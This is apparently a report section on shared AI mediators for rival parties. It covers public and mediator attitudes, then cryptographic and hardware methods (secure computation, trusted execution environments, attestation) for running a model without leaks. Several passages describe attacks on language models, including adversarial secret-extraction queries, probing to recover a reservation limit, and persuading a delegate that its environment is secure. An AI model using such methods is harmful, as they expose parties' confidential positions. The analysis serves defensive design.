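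The most useful results to publish would be how often the human arbitrators change a draft and in whose favour. Suppose they change 20 of the first 200 drafts. If ten changes help the contractor and ten help the subcontractor, the drafts contain errors but show no obvious bias. If 18 help the subcontractor, the system probably favours contractors, and its designers should find out why. A low rate of changes would be harder to interpret, since it could mean the drafts are good or that the arbitrators trust them too much.

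Commercial disputes are also good material for testing a mediator. An industry may have hundreds of closed disputes over late deliveries or extra building work. Two companies could remove the names from a sample, run a proposed system on it and compare its suggestions with the terms the original parties accepted. States with a border dispute have far fewer comparable cases, and each side may reject the other's examples.

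### How close these uses come to joint vetting

| Use | Who chose the AI | What the parties could inspect | Known effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli–Palestinian project | The organisers, with native speakers choosing the language setup | Questions, draft statements and results | A joint letter and advocacy; no known change in government policy |
| UN dialogues in Yemen and Libya | The UN | Published findings in Libya; a private company owned the platform | Informed mediators; in Libya, also reached the negotiators |
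| Dmitriev's preparation | His own side | Nothing, for the other side | Unknown |
| Construction arbitration | The American Arbitration Association | The parties can agree to the procedure, but did not design the system | Drafts decisions for a human arbitrator |

The Israeli–Palestinian project came closest to having rival parties vet an AI mediator together. Representatives of each side approved the questions, the statements and the calculation of the results, and the technical team included both Israelis and Palestinians. For the separate dialogues, native speakers of Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic helped choose the language model's instructions. They compared sets of statements without knowing which instructions had produced them, and always preferred those produced by instructions in their own language. Rival parties could use the same kind of blind comparison to choose between whole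 models.

The representatives checked only the system's inputs and outputs. They did not examine OpenAI's model for hidden behaviour or verify which program was running on its servers. They hardly needed to for this task, because the participants could read every final statement and vote it down. A bad model could still have left out good ideas.

That protection would work for the preamble to a treaty on the border district, but it would not keep State B's twelve-month figure secret.

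## What the public and professional mediators say about AI mediators

The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders had volunteered to work with an AI system. An AI mediator shared by hostile parties would also need the consent of people who dislike the idea from the start. Surveys and interviews give some idea of how these people might react, but what people say about AI mediators may differ from what they would do in their own disputes.

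### A survey of 1,850 Germans

In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested how people respond to being told that AI will help run a political discussion (*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, 2025). Their 1,850 respondents came from an online panel and matched the German adult population by age, gender, region and education. They read short descriptions of jobs such a discussion requires. The twelve jobs included recruiting a balanced group, summarising contributions, checking facts and translating.

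Each respondent saw six of the jobs, picked at random. The researchers assigned three of these to AI and three to humans, also at random. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part. They also rated the quality of the process, including whether it would be fair and whether people like them would struggle to be heard.

Assigning a job to AI modestly lowered interest, by 0.30 points, and the quality rating, by 0.29. Interest averaged 3.95 points with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1.98, so the drop was about 15% of the spread. The drop in quality was about 22% of its spread. Many respondents were a little less keen on the AI version, which falls short of refusing it.

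The size of this "AI penalty" depended on what people already thought of AI. The penalty for interest grew by 0.13 for each point that someone scored above average on a scale of perceived AI risks. By that estimate, it would be 0.56 for a person two points above average and 0.04 for a person two points below. The penalty was also smaller among people who expected AI to benefit society, and among those who thought it could develop a sense of humour or morals. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference.

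Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that people who distrust AI may stay away from discussions that use it, leaving a less representative group. Between rival parties, this could affect one side more than the other. If distrust of AI is more common in State B than in State A, a consultation about the border district would lose more of B's citizens, and its results would overstate the consensus.

Respondents were especially wary of AI summarising the discussion, organising arguments and combining opinions. Researchers tend to consider these tasks the most promising for AI, and they make up much of what the Habermas Machine does. People rated AI about the same as humans at checking facts. This comparison of individual tasks was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the overall penalty, which the researchers had planned in advance to test.

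Another German survey is closer to mediation but also shows how much depends on the wording. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) asked a representative sample of 488 people about AI in legal advice and in "legal mediation", which it defined as an AI tool that takes the place of a human judge, reads both sides' documents and proposes a solution that might or might not be binding. Respondents named a wide range of risks and benefits and weighed them against each other. But someone who objects to a binding ruling by a machine might not mind an AI mediator. The paper also cites earlier surveys in Germany and the Netherlands that found low approval for AI in the legal system, but this disapproval might not extend to AI mediators either.

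### Liking the text and refusing the process

People often like what an AI mediator writes. Observers who did not know who had written the messages preferred GPT-4's to those of human novices, and groups tended to prefer the Habermas Machine's statements to human ones. These results are compatible with the German penalty.

According to the research review in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, people tend to rate AI-written messages well when they do not know the source, but prefer human-written ones when they do. In one experiment it describes, people rated AI-written pro-vaccination messages above real ones from the CDC, the US public health agency. When the researchers named the sources, people preferred the CDC's messages and trusted the AI's less.

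People also judge AI mediators on different things depending on their role. Someone reading a statement can ask whether it is clear and whether they agree with it. Someone deciding whether to join a process may care more about who will listen to them, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that putting AI between participants may weaken their sense of having a voice. A party to a negotiation also worries that the mediator could leak information or secretly serve someone else's interests, and good writing doesn't remove those worries.

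The people who give the ratings may differ too. Suppose an organiser invites 100 people to an AI-run session, 40 decline, and 50 of the 60 who attend say they liked it. The organiser can truthfully report 83% satisfaction, although half of those invited stayed away or were not satisfied.

Finally, the German respondents never used the system, and the survey did not examine actual AI outputs, as Sharoff (2026) points out in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*. Experience may reduce people's doubts, and students trusted Bergen and Kraus's AI system more after using it for a few minutes. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept this possibility but reply that most people have to decide whether to take part before they have that experience. Two governments considering a shared mediator would also have to decide without it, unless they agreed to a trial first.

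An older experiment suggests that distrust does not come only from the label. In *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation*, Zancanaro, Stock and colleagues (2019) paired 48 Jewish students with 48 Arab students at the University of Haifa. Each pair built an illustrated story about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict from a library of pictures and 157 ready-made phrases, with each student working in Hebrew or Arabic. Half the pairs had a trained human mediator. The other half had a simple program with fixed rules, which first prompted the students to express their disagreements and later steered them towards a resolution. The researchers did not tell the students which kind of mediator they had.

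Students hardly ever felt that the mediator favoured their partner, whether it was a program (1.40, where 1 means "not at all") or a human (1.46). But they trusted the program less, rating it 4.44 out of 6 compared with 5.15 for the humans. Three quarters of the students with the program believed it was a person, so prejudice against machines probably does not explain most of the gap. The program may have behaved in a way that made students trust it less, even though it seemed fair. If this also holds for modern systems, showing that a mediator treats both sides equally would not be enough to make the parties trust it.

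Anger towards the other group fell with both kinds of mediator, but the students' willingness to compromise on the conflict did not change. The study cannot show how much the mediators contributed to the fall in anger, because it had no control group without a mediator. In pilot sessions, pairs without a mediator had failed to produce a story.

### Proposals from an opponent, a third party or a machine

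Negotiators have long known that people dislike an offer more when it comes from their opponent, an effect psychologists call reactive devaluation. In an experiment in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002), Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli-written peace plan lower when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In a second experiment, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

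*The impact of third-party communications on the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations* found that Israeli Jews responded more favourably to an appeal for Israeli concessions from an American third party than to the same appeal from a Palestinian. The size of the difference depended on whether respondents were hawks or doves.

An AI might have a similar advantage. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek, who told people that a message supporting a policy position opposed to their own came from either an AI or a human. People were more open to the position when they thought the message came from an AI. Tormala says this is because people believe AI has a great deal of information, no inherent bias and no wish to persuade them.

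*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* casts doubt on how far this goes, concluding that chatbots change people's minds despite being recognisable as AI. But the paper also gives a reason why being recognisable as AI might help: people may lose less face when a machine corrects them than when a person does. That could matter to a government that has to explain a concession at home, since "we accepted the system's proposal" may sound less like surrender than "we accepted the other side's proposal".

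No known study has asked people on two sides of a conflict to judge the same proposal labeled as coming from an AI, a neutral human or their opponent. Combining findings from separate studies could also mislead. People can see a chatbot as neutral when reading about domestic policy, but State B's officials would know if a company in State A had built the system. They might then discount its proposals as if they came from A. Joint vetting is meant to prevent this, and an experiment could test whether it does by adding a fourth label, "an AI that both sides have inspected and approved".

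### What professional mediators would hand over

Professional mediators are interested in AI mainly as an assistant. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, for about an hour each. The mediators had between one and 38 years of experience and handled workplace, family, business and small-claims disputes.

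| Help that mediators wanted from AI | Number out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Support during a session without taking it over | 16 |
| Live note-taking and suggested questions | 10 |
| Drafting the agreement | 8 |
| Charts of the issues and each side's position | 6 |
| Drafting the agenda | 4 |

One mediator said that a complicated agreement, such as one for two people who own a house together and may sell it years later, can take seven hours to draft. Sixteen mediators were also interested in using AI for "reality testing", or checking whether a party's hopes are realistic. A divorce mediator said that she cannot tell clients they are overestimating their chances in court, but that an AI could give them a probability. She also imagined a future in which AI ran the sessions and a human stepped in only when there was a problem.

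Others were less enthusiastic. One described a case in which an AI had suggested a settlement figure, and the parties became so attached to it that the talks stalled. The same mediator thought AI could replace judges more easily than mediators, because a judge weighs evidence and a mediator has to build trust and deal with emotion. This comparison is about the skills each job requires and doesn't cover how much harm a mistake would do.

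Several mediators complained about lawyers who came to posture rather than settle. Garcia Ayala and colleagues used such cases to think through an imaginary AI assistant that displays both sides' demands on a screen and marks where a deal might be possible. If a lawyer made an absurd demand to obstruct the talks, the assistant would plot it like any other, and a deal would look further away than it is. The mediator could tell the assistant to ignore the demand, but would then appear to take sides.

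The underlying difficulty, which the researchers call a "prioritization challenge", is that an assistant has to put someone's values first. These could be the values of the lead mediator, a co-mediator, the parties, the institution hosting the talks or the paying client. Bad faith makes the choice harder, because a party may ask for something other than what it wants or what the people it represents want. Payment could also distort the assistant's priorities. If its supplier earned a fee for each agreement, the assistant might favour quick settlements, and therefore the party that can decide most quickly.

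This conclusion is the researchers' own, drawn from cases the mediators supplied, and nobody has built the assistants imagined in the study. The sample is small, and the mediators in it handle divorces and workplace disputes, not wars. Even so, the problem would probably be worse for a jointly vetted mediator working without a human in charge. The two states would have to decide in advance when its instructions allow it to treat a demand as a bluff, and each would want the rule to apply only to the other side's demands.

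### A settlement reached to avoid ChatGPT's figure

Distrust of AI may occasionally help people agree. The Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* retells how Myer Sankary mediated a dispute over the wrongful termination of a lease. The landlord wanted $550,000 from the lease's guarantor, who refused to pay more than $120,000. When the talks stalled, Sankary asked ChatGPT what figure to propose, and it recommended $275,000.

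Sankary did not reveal the number. He asked the lawyers whether their clients would agree to accept it unseen if they could not settle on their own. They agreed, then went back to bargaining and settled at $270,000. Both sides were still satisfied after they learned what ChatGPT had recommended.

The Program on Negotiation suggests that the parties were sceptical of AI and settled to avoid leaving the decision to it. This is plausible, but people who deeply distrusted a chatbot would be unlikely to agree to be bound by it, as these parties just had. The arrangement in effect made ChatGPT a backup arbitrator. Any secret binding figure might have worked as well, including one from a retired judge in a sealed envelope, because both sides risked a much worse result. Sankary also knew the number throughout, so he could have steered the parties towards it without meaning to, which would help explain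 why they came within $5,000 of it.

The parties' satisfaction may have depended on that closeness. If ChatGPT had recommended $400,000, the landlord might have regretted settling. A mediator who used this method regularly could avoid both problems by having the AI seal its figure and destroying it unread after a settlement.

### Negotiators who already use AI

Professional negotiators have been trying out AI without waiting for specialised tools. Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024) report that more than a hundred humanitarian negotiators joined a 2024 summer programme on AI run by Frontline Associates, a network of such negotiators. The participants came from organisations such as Médecins Sans Frontières, the Red Cross and the United Nations, and their work includes negotiating in places affected by violent conflict.

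The same network helped organise the first AI Negotiation Forum, an online meeting on 10 and 11 January 2026, with partners that included Harvard University and the Geneva Graduate Institute. The forum's call for contributions, *Navigating Negotiation and Diplomacy in the Age of AI* (2025), listed its aims as mapping how negotiators and diplomats use AI, identifying risks and agreeing on an agenda that "ensures AI strengthens the human role". The organisers therefore began from the view that humans should stay in charge. Because the call was open, it would have attracted people interested in AI, so the meeting cannot be treated as a poll of the profession.

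For its second meeting, on 10 January 2027, the AI Negotiation Forum has shifted its focus from whether people use AI to how it fits into their daily work. In October 2026 it opened a 30-question survey on how AI is changing practitioners' tasks, judgment and teamwork, and it planned interviews and focus groups to interpret the answers. The results may show how many diplomats draft with a chatbot, but using a private assistant is very different from sharing secrets with an AI that also serves the other side.

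Practitioners also have practical reasons for caution. IFIT (2026), a conflict-resolution institute, gave six AI models three scenarios from its work in Mexico, Sudan and Syria and scored their advice out of 100. The average was 37.1, up from 26.7 a year earlier, and the best model, ChatGPT, scored 47.0. These scores would be easier to interpret alongside scores for experienced human advisers on the same scenarios. They also measure advice to one person, which may not show how well a model would mediate between parties.

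### The people nobody has asked

The respondents in these studies were members of the public, students and professional mediators. No known survey has asked officials of two rival governments whether they would use the same AI mediator. Officials could be more or less willing than these respondents. They may have better technical advice and less fear of the unfamiliar, but they also have more to lose from a leak and may need approval from security agencies that see every foreign system as a threat.

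A survey of officials would be hard to interpret even if they agreed to take part. A government that expects to benefit from delay might praise the idea of an AI mediator in public and then object to every system proposed, while one that privately wants a deal might sound doubtful to avoid looking weak. Anonymous interviews with recently retired negotiators would remove some of these incentives, though retired negotiators no longer have to live with the consequences of their answers.

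No one has measured how people's attitudes change when they can inspect the system first. Inspection might reassure them or raise new doubts. Researchers could find out by recruiting former officials from two rival countries to negotiate the simulated border dispute for real money. Some pairs would just receive an AI mediator, while others would first have a week to test it with their own technical advisers and demand changes. The researchers would ask everyone how much they trusted the system, then record whether they entered their true reservation points.

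## Systems for running a shared model without leaks or tampering

Two governments could test a mediator together and still lose their secrets if its operator later swapped in another program or read what each side typed. They need to know that the machine is running the program they approved, that nobody can read their submissions, and that the program releases only what they agreed to. Cryptographers and hardware engineers have worked on each of these problems, and a prototype from September 2026 combines several of their methods with a language model.

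### Comparing two secrets without a third party

In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao described how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. The timing question in the border dispute has the same form. State A needs at least eight months and State B will allow at most twelve, and a deal is possible if A's minimum is no higher than B's maximum.

Yao's problem gave rise to secure multi-party computation, a set of methods that let several parties calculate a result from their private data while learning nothing about each other's data beyond what the result reveals. One common method, the garbled circuit, works roughly like this:

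1. The states write the calculation as a circuit, a network of small steps that each combine ones and zeros.
2. State A invents two random keys for every point in the circuit, one to stand for "one" and the other for "zero", and uses them to encrypt each step's table of results.
3. State B receives the encrypted circuit and the keys for A's number. It gets the keys for its own number through an exchange that hides from A which keys it took.
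4. B works through the circuit. At each step its keys unlock a single entry in the table, which is the key for the next step, so B never sees the values in between.
5. The states decode only the final answer, "deal possible" or "no deal".

With multi-party computation, each state runs its part on its own computer and needs no go-between. This is enough for a negotiation over one number, and it requires no AI. Researchers have also used the method to let automated negotiators search for a deal on several linked issues while keeping their scoring formulas private. But each side has to state its position in numbers or formulas, which rules out conditions such as "if inspections prove adequate".

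A language model can handle such conditions. Because the model is a long calculation, the two states could in principle run all of it as a multi-party computation. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) measured the time and data this takes for a model with seven billion weights. An ordinary computer took about 0.05 seconds per test question. Two computers running the model jointly took about 12 seconds and exchanged about 39 gigabytes of data per question.

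Governments could wait 12 seconds, or even a day, for a one-word answer that might prevent a war. But the wait grows with the length of the text and the size of the model, and a mediator may have to read thousands of pages. The most efficient systems also assume that both parties follow the procedure, so hostile states would need one of the existing versions that don't rely on this assumption.

### A language model as the trusted third party

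Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose a different approach, which they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties send their secrets to a language model in a sealed environment, after agreeing on four things. For the border dispute, these might be:

- the model, down to its exact weights
- the prompt, such as "Say whether these two positions are compatible"
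- the input limits, such as one page of text from each state
- the output limits, such as the words "yes" and "no" and nothing else

The environment also has to be stateless, meaning the model keeps nothing from one use to the next. It must let data enter and leave only by the agreed routes, and the parties must be able to verify all of this. Finally, the model must be good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that rival research groups could use such a system to learn whether they are working on the same question without showing each other their plans.

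Output limits give strong protection because an ordinary program can enforce them whatever the model does. If the program lets out only "yes" or "no", even a model that one side has tricked or corrupted can reveal only one yes-or-no fact per use. A mediator that drafts a 300-word compromise is far more useful, but a corrupted one could hide a secret in its choice of words.

Cryptographers can prove that a garbled circuit is correct and private, given certain mathematical assumptions. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove this for a model that follows instructions in ordinary language, because the instructions do not define one exact calculation. They also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, on checking whether solutions to a map-colouring puzzle were valid. It was right only 35% of the time and identified 14% of the valid solutions. Current models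 are much stronger, but the parties would still rely on test results instead of a proof.

The same model more often wrote correct code for checking a solution. So each state could have its own AI translate its position into precise terms, for example turning "adequate inspections" into "at least ten visits a year", and the states could then compare the results by multi-party computation. No shared machine would see either state's position. But the states would first have to agree on which terms to use, and a mediator that never sees the full positions is less likely to come up with a new compromise.

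To check everything that runs, the parties need the complete code and weights, which in practice restricts them to open models. But a party with the weights can also practise attacks on its own computers until it finds an input that makes the model misbehave.

### How each party checks what is running

The hardware for such an environment already exists in some form. A trusted execution environment (TEE) runs a program in isolation and is supposed to prevent even the machine's operator from reading or altering it. Major cloud companies rent out machines with TEEs. In the tests by Rajore and colleagues, the seven-billion-weight model took only about 1% longer to run in a TEE than on an unprotected machine.

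A state that sends its secrets to a distant machine needs evidence that the machine really has a TEE and is running the right program in it. Remote attestation provides this as a signed proof from the hardware:

1. Both states examine the program and calculate its hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing even one letter of the program produces a different hash.
2. The operator starts the program, and the hardware calculates the hash of what it has loaded.
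3. Each state sends the machine a fresh random number, called a nonce.
4. The hardware signs the hash and the nonce together with a secret key inside the chip: attestation = Sign(secret key; hash of the program, nonce).
5. Each state checks the signature with a matching public key, which the chip's manufacturer has certified. It also checks that the hash is the one it expected and that the nonce is its own, since an old recording would contain a different number.
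6. If everything matches, each state sends its position in encrypted form, and only the program inside the TEE can decrypt it.

Each state can run these checks with its own software. For a mediator, the hash has to cover the model's weights and instructions as well as the surrounding code. If the operator changed "split the difference" to "split the difference and round in A's favour", the hash would change and B could refuse to send anything.

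Attestation proves that a particular program ran on particular hardware, but not that the program is fair, accurate or free of hidden triggers. If both states had approved a model with a hidden bias towards long timetables, its attestation would still be valid. They would have to test the model's behaviour separately to find the bias.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) shows how a TEE could support a commercial negotiation. An inventor has to reveal an idea to persuade an investor to pay, but the investor could then use the idea without paying. In the proposed design, AI delegates for both sides discuss the invention inside a TEE. If they reach a deal, the program releases the idea and the payment together; otherwise it deletes the session. The investor also sets a maximum budget, which limits the damage if its delegate makes a mistake.

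An AI delegate also has to decide whether its surroundings are safe enough for it to share a secret. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested ten language models as the inventor's delegate and scored how much each revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the delegate learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in a TEE | 0.30 |
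| It was in a TEE, with no proof | 0.45 |
| It was in a TEE, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It was in a TEE, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models became more guarded when the attestation failed. When it passed, seven revealed more than they had on the unproven claim, but three revealed less. On average, the unproven claim raised disclosure far more than adding proof did, so an opponent might get secrets out of a delegate just by telling it that the room is secure. The experiment simulated the TEE and the attestations, and the models might behave differently in a real deployment. Still, a government would be wise to have ordinary software check the attestation and withhold the secret from its delegate until the check succeeds.

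### The prototype of September 2026

A TEE does not stop a model from revealing a secret in its answer. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a system intended to prevent this. They assume that the parties distrust one another and the server's operator, and that a party may send questions designed to extract secrets, know how the defences work, and keep adjusting its attacks.

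The prototype handles three kinds of task. In the first, one party holds a private document and others ask questions about it. In the second, several parties hold private lists and learn only which categories the lists share. For example, three parties with lists of prescribed drugs could learn that all of them prescribe blood thinners, but not which blood thinners. The third is searching a private database.

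The system has two defences against leaks. The first is a form of training. While the model answers a question, an algorithm makes small changes to the numbers inside it to push it towards revealing a secret, and training adjusts the model to resist. The training also penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The second defence is a separate model that reads every answer before release. If it detects a secret, the system rewrites the answer to remove it.

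Duddu and He tested three small open models with seven to nine billion weights. The table gives the share of answers that revealed a secret from the private document, directly or in paraphrase, when an attacker wrote the questions.

| Model | No defences | With training | With training and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% | 21% | 2% |

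Other questions asked the models to describe or spell out a secret instead of stating it. With both defences, these questions drew out the secret 2% to 5% of the time in the document task. Training alone sometimes increased leakage. In the database task, it raised Gemma's leakage on such questions from 67% to 89%, and adding the monitor cut it to 5%.

The defences reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases. Scores in the document task fell by less than 0.02 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the correct answer. The largest drop was in the task with private lists, where Gemma's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests fell by between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points.

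The defences also slowed answers from two or three seconds to about 11 with the monitor, and to about 40 if the system had to rewrite the answer. Attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time, apart from about a minute at the start to calculate the hash of the weights. These delays would hardly matter in diplomacy. Database searches scale badly because the system reads every record each time to hide which ones are relevant. Duddu and He consider this impractical above 100,000 records.

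The leakage figures are encouraging but probably understate how hard the problem would be in mediation. An automatic tool identified secrets by searching for names, places, dates and contact details. Duddu and He acknowledge that anything the tool missed did not count as a leak, so the true rate may be higher. The tool might miss a sentence such as "our coalition would not survive another winter". The judge that checked for paraphrased secrets was a copy of the model used as the monitor, so it may have missed the same leaks.

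More importantly, the researchers removed every question whose correct answer overlapped with a secret, so the model could always answer well without revealing one. A mediator cannot separate useful answers from secrets as cleanly, because its answers are useful only if they depend on what the parties have told it in confidence.

### How a permitted answer can reveal a secret

Suppose State B will accept any delay up to 83 on a scale from 0 to 100, and has entered this limit into a mediator that answers only "yes" or "no". State A may ask "is a deal possible?" as often as it likes, changing its own minimum each time. A can find B's limit by roughly halving the remaining range with each question.

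| Question | Minimum that A enters | Answer | B's limit must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Yes | 50 to 100 |
| 2 | 75 | Yes | 75 to 100 |
| 3 | 88 | No | 75 to 87 |
| 4 | 81 | Yes | 81 to 87 |
| 5 | 84 | No | 81 to 83 |
| 6 | 82 | Yes | 82 or 83 |
| 7 | 83 | Yes | 83 |

Seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, which is enough to identify any value on the 101-point scale. The hardware works correctly, every attestation is valid, and no answer contains a secret that a monitor could remove.

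The simplest protection is to let the parties use the mediator only once. A then learns only whether B's limit is above or below the figure A entered. But both states may want another try after a "no", particularly if they suspect that one of them exaggerated. They could allow a few attempts, accepting that each one may halve each side's uncertainty about the other's limit.

A stateless model keeps no record of past answers, so limiting attempts would require either a separate program to count them or a machine that needs both states' approval for each session. The operator must also be unable to restart the machine and feed it copies of old submissions. For example, the program could create a new decryption key for each session and destroy it at the end, which makes the old copies unreadable. In commerce, a company could get around the limit by asking through several subsidiaries, so the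 contract would have to count them as one party.

Another protection is to make submissions binding, so that each probe is a real offer. Suppose a "yes" commits both states to a withdrawal time halfway between their figures. If both are honest, A enters eight months, B enters twelve, and they get ten. If A enters thirteen to test B's limit, the talks fail. This risk discourages wild guesses, but A can still gain from moderate exaggeration, since it could enter eleven and get eleven and a half months instead of ten.

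Duddu and He offer a tool that could help make submissions binding. The TEE signs a hash of each party's input, which fixes what the party submitted without publishing it. A hash can still reveal a short secret, although Duddu and He write that these hashes reveal nothing about the input. If B's whole submission were a number from 0 to 100, anyone who saw the hash could hash all 101 numbers and find the match. To prevent this, B would need to add a long random string to its number before the machine hashed it.

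A proposal usually reveals more than a "yes" does. If A's limit is eight months and A knows that the mediator always suggests the midpoint, a proposal of ten months lets A calculate B's limit as 2 × 10 − 8 = 12 months. A mediator that picked at random from the acceptable range would reveal less, but some of its proposals would be much better for one side.

### Who keeps the machine

Manufacturers designed TEEs for servers in guarded data centres, and they work less well against someone with physical access to the machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a person can cheaply forge attestations, so that a machine appears to be running a protected program when it is not. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protection. The researchers expect the weakness to last, because Intel has said it cannot fix current chips with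 a software update.

This undermines the hope that rivals could use a TEE without trusting its operator. If State A kept the mediator in its own capital, it could forge the proof that State B relies on.

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a partial remedy. The organisation that hosts a machine signs a certificate for the chip's unique identification number, so anyone who checks an attestation can confirm that it came from a chip in that organisation's care and not from one in an attacker's workshop. The extra check takes a few milliseconds. But the scheme assumes that the organisation keeps attackers away from its machines, so it does not protect against a dishonest host. The two states would still have to find a host they both trust, or guard the machine together.

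### Who made the chip

Duddu and He assume that every party trusts the hardware manufacturer, and they leave out of scope side channels, which are unintended clues to what a computer is doing, such as its timing or power use. The prototype does block one side channel by making every answer take the same time to produce, but parties would need other defences for the rest.

A customer who trusts the manufacturer has to accept several things that are hard to check. According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), users must believe that the chip's design is as secure as claimed, that the factory followed the design, that nobody kept a copy of the chip's secret key, and that the key is hard to extract. A manufacturer with a copy of the key could sign a statement that a machine was running the approved mediator when it was running something else.

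Two companies in a contract dispute can probably accept this risk, since Intel or Nvidia has little reason to damage its whole business to help one of them. But the prototype ran on Intel and Nvidia hardware, and both companies are American, so in a dispute between the United States and China, the Chinese government would have to assume that Washington might compel them to help. The American government would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

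China has already expressed this kind of suspicion. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that someone could track or remotely shut down the H20 chips Nvidia was selling in China (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. By November 2026 a bill requiring such functions was one of three chip-security bills that the Senate might add to the annual defence bill. A congressman said in an interview that Nvidia had privately told him it could comply (relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Such a law would make it harder to convince China that the chips have no other hidden functions, even though a chip that reports its location does not necessarily reveal what it is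 computing.

One of several proposals for depending less on the manufacturer is to change who approves a chip's software. Many chips will start only with software signed by an approved party, usually the manufacturer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that it may be feasible to transfer this signing authority to a verifier that the parties choose. This would give the two states control over the software, but it would not fix a flaw in the chip's circuits.

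*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a mechanism that manufacturers could add to AI chips to act as a trusted third party between states. The design would be fully open source, so anyone could audit it. Each state's engineers would also have to confirm that the factory had followed the design, which they might do by taking apart a random sample of finished chips. This works only if the remaining chips come from the same batch and nobody can replace them afterwards.

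The parties could also combine hardware from different suppliers. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (2022) proposes splitting a system across several kinds of secure hardware so that no single kind becomes the point of attack. How well this works depends on whether the states fear tampering or leaks. To guard against tampering, they could run the same mediator on an American and a Chinese machine and accept only answers that match. But both machines would then hold both states' secrets, so a leak in either would expose them.

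To prevent leaks, the states would have to split each secret so that no single machine holds all of it. Stephenson and colleagues calculate when this would deter hardware providers from stealing a secret. Suppose k providers must collude, each has a chance p of getting caught, and all receive a penalty C if any of them is caught. A secret is then safe if its value is at most k × C × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/(1 − p)ᵏ. With a 30% chance of detection, one provider can safely hold a secret worth up to 0.43 times the penalty, while three can protect one worth nearly six times as much as the penalty. The calculation does not fit rival states well, because a provider that steals a secret for its own government may receive a reward instead of a penalty. A language model also needs the whole secret to use it, so the machines would have to bring the pieces together in one place or run the model by multi-party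 computation, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

The last option is to assume that the chip may be hostile and give it no way to communicate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre that rival states both trust, perhaps in a neutral country. According to the paper, no one knows what it would take to be confident in every supplier, building such a centre might take years of collaboration, and open-source processors are far slower than the best AI chips. But it also says several layers of ordinary security might be enough even with untrustworthy chips.

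A mediator for one negotiation would need much less computing power than a data centre provides. The prototype's models ran on a single graphics processor, and negotiators who could wait hours for an answer might accept a slower chip that both sides had inspected. The states could put the machine in a shielded room without a network connection, have guards from both sides watch it, and destroy it after the talks. A hidden function in the chip could then leak secrets only through the mediator's answers, so restricting those answers to a short list would limit how much it could reveal.

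## How adversaries could test and certify the same machine

Guards, shielding and attestation can keep an approved machine unchanged, but they do not help two rivals decide whether to approve it. Nuclear arms control offers the closest precedent for that decision. Since the late 1980s, engineers have tried to build a device that can examine a country's warhead in front of foreign inspectors, give them a true answer and reveal nothing else.

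### A lamp that both sides have to believe

Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle some of its nuclear warheads. The country presents a sealed container and declares that a warhead is inside. The inspectors may not open it, because the warhead's design is secret and could help them build a weapon. They could measure the radiation coming through the walls, but a full measurement would also reveal details of the design.

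An information barrier is a device that inspects secret data and releases only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. For warheads, it consists of a radiation detector and a small computer. The computer compares the readings with criteria both sides have agreed on, lights a green or red lamp, and deletes the readings.

The country that owns the warhead, called the host, must be sure that no secret gets out, even if the machine breaks down, and the inspectors must be sure that the answer is genuine. Alexander Glaser explained in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the lamp turn green whenever it likes.

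Engineers call the host's check certification and the inspectors' check authentication. According to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), either is fairly easy alone, but each side wants to be the last to examine the device. Inspectors who have it last could hide a transmitter in it, and a host who has it last could add a secret switch. With an AI mediator, each state would have both worries, because each puts in secrets and relies on the answer.

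### What rivals have managed to build

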